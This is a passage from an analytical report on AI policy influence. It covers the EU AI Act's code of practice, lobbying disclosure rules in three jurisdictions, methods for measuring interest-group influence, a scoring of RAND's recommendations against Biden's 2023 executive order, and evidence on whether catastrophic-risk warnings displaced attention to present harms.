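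The December compromise gave every developer of a general-purpose model some duties, such as documenting the model and respecting copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies failed to remove binding rules but avoided the stricter ones for most models. FLI cared most about the largest models, so it probably lost less than groups worried about everyday uses of AI.

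The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. One of his vice-chairs was Rajkumar, who had once been the only specialist in Hogarth's department. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, which Coefficient Giving funds, was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance.

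Under the July 2025 code, developers of the most powerful models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three are long-standing concerns of AI safety groups. Digital-rights groups complained that successive drafts had demoted discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights. These groups have their own funders, including the European AI & Society Fund, whose *Annual report 2025* lists 17 funding partners and 60 supported organisations, more than half of which work on social and environmental justice.

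Companies also had privileged access to the drafting, because the Commission held separate workshops for model developers and the experts. Most of the large developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### What each system discloses

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must register | In-house and outside lobbyists who pass set thresholds | Consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for clients | In-house and outside lobbyists who want to meet commissioners, their advisers or Commission managers |
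| Visible spending | Quarterly lobbying totals | None | Yearly estimates in bands; total budgets for non-commercial groups |
| Advocacy groups' funders | Mostly hidden | Mostly hidden | Non-commercial groups must name large contributors |
| Published meetings | No general duty | Ministers and the most senior civil servants | Commissioners, their advisers, Commission managers and members of the European Parliament |

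Britain's lobbying rules require less disclosure from ControlAI than the EU's would. It lobbies British politicians through its own staff, so it doesn't have to register or report what it spends. MPs don't have to publish their meetings with it either. To meet a European commissioner, it would have to register and name its large funders.

British records show more about industry, because companies tend to go to ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings and all non-industry groups together had 28. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found a similar imbalance in Brussels, where industry accounted for more than four-fifths of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in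 2023. But a meeting doesn't always mean that a company has influence, since a minister may meet a company to put pressure on it.

The EU's records also mostly leave out meetings in national capitals, where companies could lobby the French, German and Italian governments before those governments tried to remove the binding rules in 2023.

The public can learn little from any of these systems about experts inside government. Briefing ministers is part of an official's job, so no register records it. The public could read the AI Security Institute's November letter only because Burnham had it published.

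### Whether advisers matter more where election money matters less

The British and European cases fit the idea that expert advisers gain influence where campaign money is less important. Experts built the institute in Britain and led the drafting of the code in the EU. But they had less control over whether there was a binding law. Britain has none despite its experts' warnings, and the EU's law depended on a bargain between politicians under pressure from companies and campaigners.

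The United States is a problem for the theory, because experts worked inside its government too, even though election spending there was already enormous. Jason Matheny and Benjamin Buchanan advised the Biden White House, and RAND made recommendations for the 2023 executive order. Super PACs devoted to AI came later, so the theory might better explain Congress in 2026.

A simpler explanation for Britain is that its government is centralised. A prime minister with a majority largely controls what the Commons votes on, so one trusted adviser may matter more than 93 signatures. That would be true even if British parties spent as much as American ones. The EU case can't show which explanation is right, because it differs from the American case in many other ways. It also isn't fully independent of the British case, since Bengio and Rajkumar worked on both.

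Germany would be a better test, because coalition parties and state governments share power there and election campaigns cost far less than in the United States. If advisers inside the German government had as much influence as those in London, centralised power would be a less convincing explanation of why advisers have influence. ControlAI has begun briefing politicians in Germany, but lgonza considered that work too recent to compare with the British campaign.

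## How to judge who has influence

Political scientists study influence in several ways. They compare what a group wanted with what it got, follow a decision through documents, ask insiders, map the ties between organisations, or compare countries, such as Britain and Germany, to see whether advisers matter as much where power is divided. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008), Andreas Dür reviewed three of these methods and explained why influence is hard to measure. A group can use several channels at once, such as public testimony and a private briefing. Its opponents lobby too, so a group that seems to have failed may have prevented a much worse outcome for itself. It may also have had its influence at a stage nobody is studying, for instance by getting a subject onto the agenda years before a vote. Dür recommended combining methods because each has different weaknesses.

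### What a group wanted and what it got

To measure preference attainment, a researcher picks a set of decisions, records what each group wanted before each one, and calculates how close the outcome came to that position. This requires dated statements of position, such as letters to a committee, and a scale to place them on. Suppose a safety group wants companies to report accidents within 3 days, a trade association wants 30, and the law sets the limit at 12. The two groups' positions are 27 days apart and the legal limit is 9 days from the safety group's position, so the safety group scores 1 − 9/27, or 67%. The trade association scores 33%.

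The most common error is to mistake luck for influence. For example, the bill's author may have wanted 12 days all along. Groups can also distort their scores by asking for more than they expect to get, and they get no credit for preventing a worse outcome.

Opponents of new rules are especially likely to look influential, because most proposals fail no matter who lobbies against them. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues showed how often proposals fail. To avoid studying only famous fights, they asked randomly chosen Washington lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently. They followed the resulting 98 issues over four years and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue into a "side".

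Policy had not changed on about 60% of the issues by the end. When it did change, it usually changed a lot. The side with more money won only about half the time, and having allies inside government predicted success better than money did.

Money may still matter more than this suggests. Baumgartner and colleagues pointed out that existing policy already reflects the advantages rich groups had in earlier fights. They also noted that rich and poor groups often end up on the same side, as Anthropic and some very small nonprofits did on SB 53. But their results still help correct misjudgments about influence in AI politics. The Center for AI Policy lobbied for about two years without passing its bill, which is a normal result and little evidence of how competent it was. An opponent of AI laws could have had a long list of victories over the same two years by doing nothing. Election win rates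 are misleading for a similar reason.

### Following the documents

Process tracing means reconstructing one decision step by step. The researcher lists rival explanations, asks what evidence each would have left, and looks for it in drafts, emails, calendars and interviews.

Some evidence is necessary for a claim but does little to prove it. If RAND influenced President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, its staff must have reached the drafters before the text was final. RAND acknowledges making recommendations, so the claim passes what political scientists call a "hoop test". A "smoking gun" would be much stronger evidence, such as a RAND draft containing an unusual phrase that appeared in the White House's text only after the draft arrived. Failing to find one would not rule out RAND's influence, because most such documents are private.

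Researchers who use this method often stop at the first story that fits. They also depend on the accounts of participants, who remember their own part best. The committee analyses of California's AI bills reduce both problems, because staff wrote them at the time and recorded objections from several sides.

### Asking people who were there

In a reputation survey, a researcher asks officials, lobbyists and journalists which organisations influenced a decision, and compares their answers. She needs respondents from every side. She also needs to ask about a particular decision, because a general question such as "who matters in AI policy?" mostly measures fame. Even then, a Senate aide surveyed after Politico's 2023 articles on Open Philanthropy might name its grantees because she had read about them.

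For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 the capture of academics, and 9 the management of information. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

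This fear differs from the one David Sacks and other critics of Anthropic have expressed, that companies want strict rules to crush start-ups. The interviews are a good guide to which channels deserve investigation. But 15 mentions out of 17 show that experts share a belief, which they may have picked up from the same articles and from one another. The mentions can't show that a company set the agenda on a particular bill.

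In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt doubt that any score can replace informed judgement. They argue that politics is too unpredictable for funders to judge a campaign by whether its bill passed. They would rather judge the organisation over many years, by how well it adapts and whether others in politics take it seriously.

SB 1047 shows why the timing of an evaluation matters. An evaluator in December 2024 would have recorded a veto, but a year later would have recorded a law that grew out of the vetoed bill. Biden's order would have looked more successful in an early evaluation than in a later one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and, in a new order (Federal Register, 2025), told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's.

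The weakness of relying on judgement is that the best-informed judges are usually insiders. In AI safety, someone who knows the organisations well enough to evaluate them may well have worked for the funder that wants the evaluation, or applied to it for money.

### Mapping connections

In a network analysis, a researcher lists people or organisations, records the ties between them (grants, shared staff, co-written papers), and calculates who is central and who connects otherwise separate groups. She needs either all the ties or a fair sample.

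Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes some typical ties. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in AI safety. A map of these ties would therefore place Coefficient Giving very close to the government's AI experts.

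A short path between two organisations on a network map gives people a chance to pass on their views. It doesn't show that they did, or who persuaded whom. Maps also exaggerate how close-knit a group is if researchers have studied it more closely than others. For example, few people have recorded the marriages of chip lobbyists as carefully as those of people in AI safety.

An account of who has influence is more useful if it can be tested. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety attributed the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". A researcher could check whether the surge came before or after the grants, and whether it was weaker among scientists with no ties to these funders.

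### Comparing with cases where the group was absent

The most direct way to find out what a group changed is to compare decisions it tried to influence with similar ones it left alone. The comparison is strongest when the group's targets are chosen at random. Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) reports an experiment in New Hampshire, where supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill emailed randomly chosen legislators. The emails substantially increased support for the bill. But *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four experiments with lobbyists in two state legislatures that found no such effect.

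AI groups could run experiments like these cheaply. ControlAI could pick half of the next hundred British legislators on its list at random, contact only those, and compare what the two halves later said and signed. Some of the legislators it didn't contact would hear about the campaign from colleagues, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

Most comparisons are not randomised, and people who make them often overlook other differences between the cases. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 with little visible help from AI safety groups. The law dealt with discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. California's SB 53, which safety groups sponsored, dealt mainly with catastrophic risks. This suggests that safety groups affect which risks a state addresses more than whether it regulates AI at all, but California is also home to most of the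 leading developers, which gives its legislators their own reason to think about the most advanced models.

### Did Biden's order follow RAND's advice?

Senator Ted Cruz made a preference attainment claim in his 2024 letter to RAND when he wrote that Biden's order "captures all six" recommendations from a RAND official's testimony. In the copy published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he uses a footnote to tell readers to compare the testimony with the order, but he doesn't say which clauses match.

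The official was Jeff Alstott, who had circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI that spring. On September 19, about six weeks before Biden signed the order, he gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023). The table compares them with the text of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register 2023).

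| What Alstott recommended | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of very large computing clusters should report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Made owners report clusters. Planned rules to make cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models. Did not require owners to secure clusters. | Partial |
| Developers of the most powerful models should have to keep them from being stolen or leaked | Made developers report their security measures, without requiring any | Weaker |
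| Independent assessors should review models before and during training and before release, and unsafe models could be held back | Made developers report the results of their safety tests. Created no independent review and no power to hold a model back. | Mostly absent |
| Companies and agencies should have a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing general. The closest measure is a programme to track clinical errors caused by AI. | Absent |
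| Sellers of made-to-order genetic material, and of machines that make it, should have to check their customers | Encouraged sellers to screen customers, and planned to make federally funded researchers buy from those that follow a government framework | Weaker |
| Sellers should have to screen orders above a set length for dangerous sequences | Encouraged screening under the same framework, with no set length | Weaker |

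Biden's order dealt with the same subjects as five of Alstott's six recommendations, but it imposed none of the six in full. Cruz was wrong whichever of these standards counts as a match. Biden also left out the power to hold back unsafe models, the idea closest to Alstott's licensing plan, though he probably could not have created that power without Congress.

Suppose Cruz had been right that the match was perfect. The strength of that evidence would depend on how likely each recommendation was to appear without RAND, and on whether the recommendations tended to appear together. The probabilities in the next table are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

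| Chance that each recommendation appears without RAND | All six appear, if independent | At least five appear, if independent | All six appear, if they form two packages | All six appear, if they form one package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 66% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 11% | 25% | 50% |

The 26% comes from multiplying six 0.8s together, which assumes that the recommendations are independent, meaning that whether one appears has no bearing on the others. That is unlikely here, because an official who worries about AI and biological weapons will probably want sellers of genetic material to check both their customers and their orders. Biden's executive order covers both checks in one subsection. If the recommendations on AI form one package and those on genetic material another, the chance of a full match is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If all six form a single package, it is 80%.

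These figures are the chances of a match if RAND had no influence. To estimate the chance that RAND had influence, given the match, a reader also needs a starting belief about how likely influence was. Suppose she starts at 50% and is sure that influence would produce a full match. After seeing six out of six, she should raise her estimate to 98% if each recommendation had an independent 50% chance of appearing anyway, but only to 56% if all six were one package with an 80% chance of appearing anyway.

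There is some evidence that the White House would have adopted parts of Alstott's recommendations without his testimony. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) records that in July 2023, two months before the testimony, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ETO AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* says they promised outside testing for biological and cyber risks, shared information about risks, and better protection for unreleased models. These promises overlap with three of his recommendations, so for at least some of them, 80% seems a more realistic estimate than 50% of the chance that the order would have included them anyway. But the overlap did not guarantee inclusion, since the companies promised to share information and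 the order still had no general safe harbour for doing so.

The most suggestive detail is that Alstott proposed security rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Biden's reporting rules used the same threshold. Many people wanted security rules for powerful models, but they could have chosen a different threshold, as the EU did with 10^25. But the figure may have come from the White House. The order was probably well advanced by mid-September, and Alstott, a former White House official, may have known what was in it.

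It would also help to score other experts' advice against the order in the same way. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) shows that two others testified alongside Alstott, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Dewey Murdick of CSET. If Allen's advice matched the order as well as Alstott's did, and Allen had no part in drafting it, Alstott's score would be very weak evidence that he influenced it.

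Without that comparison, the testimony adds little to RAND's own statement that it made recommendations. Any influence it shows would also be narrow, because nearly all the matching text is in two of the eight parts of Section 4, which is one of the order's 13 sections.

### Whether catastrophe displaced present harms

Agenda influence is harder to measure than influence on a text, because there may be no clause to trace. The main dispute about it in AI politics is whether warnings of catastrophe have drawn attention away from harms that AI already causes. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the claim of such a shift the "Distraction Argument". Its supporters say that talent, money and attention are limited, so work on speculative disasters leaves less for people whom AI is hurting now, many of them already marginalised. To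 show that this has happened, they would need evidence that present harms would have received more of these resources without the warnings.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the safety community spreads its ideas. They examined career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, according to Princeton CITP, the research centre where Ahmed was a fellow. They argue that these activities reinforce one another, and that members' jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations give the community a continuing say in debates about AI. This plausibly explains how a small group got a hearing. But they did not closely study researchers who work on present harms, so they can't show that those researchers lost anything.

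Public concern is the easiest part of the argument to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, AI causing harm now, or AI's benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. Participants overall were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

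Voters can worry about two AI risks at once more easily than a Senate aide can find time for meetings on both. If Jason Green-Lowe's estimate is right and the average aide has at most half an hour a year for AI, one meeting on biological weapons could leave no time to discuss hiring software. The experiments don't address this version of the argument, which seems the strongest.

Biden's order gives a mixed picture. It has separate sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, so present harms stayed on the agenda even in the document that critics most associate with the safety network. Biden asked for guidance on discrimination in hiring and tenant screening. He also told his budget office to set minimum practices, based partly on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, for agencies whose use of AI affects people's rights.

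Biden's executive order on AI imposed its firmest new duties on private companies in the section on powerful models, where he used the Defense Production Act to make them report. In much of the civil rights section, he asked agencies to study, coordinate or publish guidance. A critic could reasonably say that catastrophic risk got the compulsory measures. But the reason may have been legal, since the Act concerns national defence and Biden may have had no equally convenient power over biased hiring tools.

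Colorado weakened its law on discrimination in 2026, after California and New York had passed laws on catastrophic risk. The known pressure on Colorado came from businesses and the Justice Department, not from safety groups, so the timing alone doesn't make it a clear case of displacement.

Government AI safety institutes are another possible case. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue that governments designed these institutes to study the most advanced models and gave them no mandate to check systems already in use. They count fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in a decade, although Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms. One unpublished audit found that a system that scored 3.9 million children for risk of harm mostly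 detected poverty.

That is good evidence of neglect, though the publisher, the Eticas Foundation, carries out such audits and wants funders to require them. It is weaker evidence of displacement, because the audits were already scarce years before the first safety institute opened in 2023, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard mainly blame funders who don't ask for them.

Research on AI safety and AI ethics has grown, but researchers in the two fields mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller filtered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, using keywords and then a language model, and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics from 2020 to 2025. Based on keywords, they classed 2,874 papers as safety, 2,959 as ethics and 609 as both. The yearly total rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links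 between the two.

The 83.1% figure may overstate the divide between safety and ethics research. It is consistent with the separate figures for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%) if every collaboration was counted as safety, ethics or a link between the two. In that case, authors with a mixed record, who make up 51% of the network, must have been left out or assigned to one camp. Even if the fields are that separate, it doesn't follow that safety research has displaced ethics research. Ethics research has kept pace with safety research overall, though it might have grown faster without the competition.

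Erich Grunewald's *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023) has the same problem. It looked at policy, web searches, social media followings and fundraising, and found little sign that present harms had lost attention. But ChatGPT drew attention to every aspect of AI at about the same time as the warnings of catastrophe, so present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they would have without those warnings.

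### Who pays for work on present harms

Groups that work on present harms have large funders of their own. In November 2023, on the day Britain's AI safety summit opened, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Open Society, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, pledged more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. In October 2025 a partly overlapping group of ten launched Humanity AI, which promised $500 million over five years for work on subjects such as democracy, education, labour and culture. Individual organisations can be small. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after Google forced her out, and it started in 2021 with $3.7 million from Ford, MacArthur and others.

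Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, compared with the $566 million that Manifund counted for AI safety in 2025. But most AI safety money pays for technical research and training, so a fairer comparison is with the $140 million that Coefficient Giving's governance and policy team directed that year. The gap in money for policy work is therefore probably much smaller than the gap between the totals, though the $140 million leaves out other safety funders and the pledge leaves out what Humanity AI's members give separately.

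Safety groups also probably did not take this money from anyone else. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn fund AI safety because they fear a catastrophe, and there is little reason to think they would otherwise have paid for research on biased hiring tools. The timing of the 2023 pledge suggests that alarm about AI may have helped other AI causes raise money. The funders do not divide neatly into two camps either, since the Packard Foundation joined both pledges and paid for meetings of scientists on catastrophic risk.

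Foundations that fund work on present harms can shape the debate in the same ways as Coefficient Giving. But reporters and members of Congress have given them much less attention, so the public record makes it look as if only one side has funders.

So far, the evidence is fairly strong that warnings of catastrophe don't make the public care less about present harms. It is still unknown whether the warnings take up the time of officials, and their calendars would be a better guide to that than surveys.

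### The records that would help most

Some of the missing documents will eventually become public. Under the Presidential Records Act, people can request a president's records five years after he leaves office, which for Biden means January 2030. A president can restrict some of them, including confidential advice, for up to 12 years. Other records belong to funders, think tanks and legislators, who could publish them now.

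The table lists the most useful records first.

| Record | Who has it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Dated White House drafts of the 2023 order, with comments | The National Archives | Whether the 10^26 threshold and other clauses appeared before or after RAND sent its text |
| RAND's own drafts for the order | RAND | What the White House rejected as well as what it accepted, which a fair score needs |
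| Dated drafts of AI bills, with the source of each change | Legislators and governors | Who asked for particular changes, such as the removal of audits from SB 53 |
| Calendars of officials and aides who handle AI, from 2021 onwards | Congress and federal agencies | Whether meetings on catastrophic risk replaced meetings on present harms or came on top of them |
| Offices that wanted a fellow and didn't get one | Horizon and TechCongress | What similar offices did without a fellow |
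| Rejected grant applications, and the goals set for successful ones | Funders | Whether funders screen out unpopular views, and whether grantees achieved what they set out to do or claimed credit afterwards |
| Lobbying reports that state the clause and the position taken | Nobody, because the law doesn't require this detail | How often each group gets what it asks for, across hundreds of bills |
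| Names of large donors to 501(c)(4) groups | The groups themselves | Whose interests to investigate, though not whether the money changed anything |
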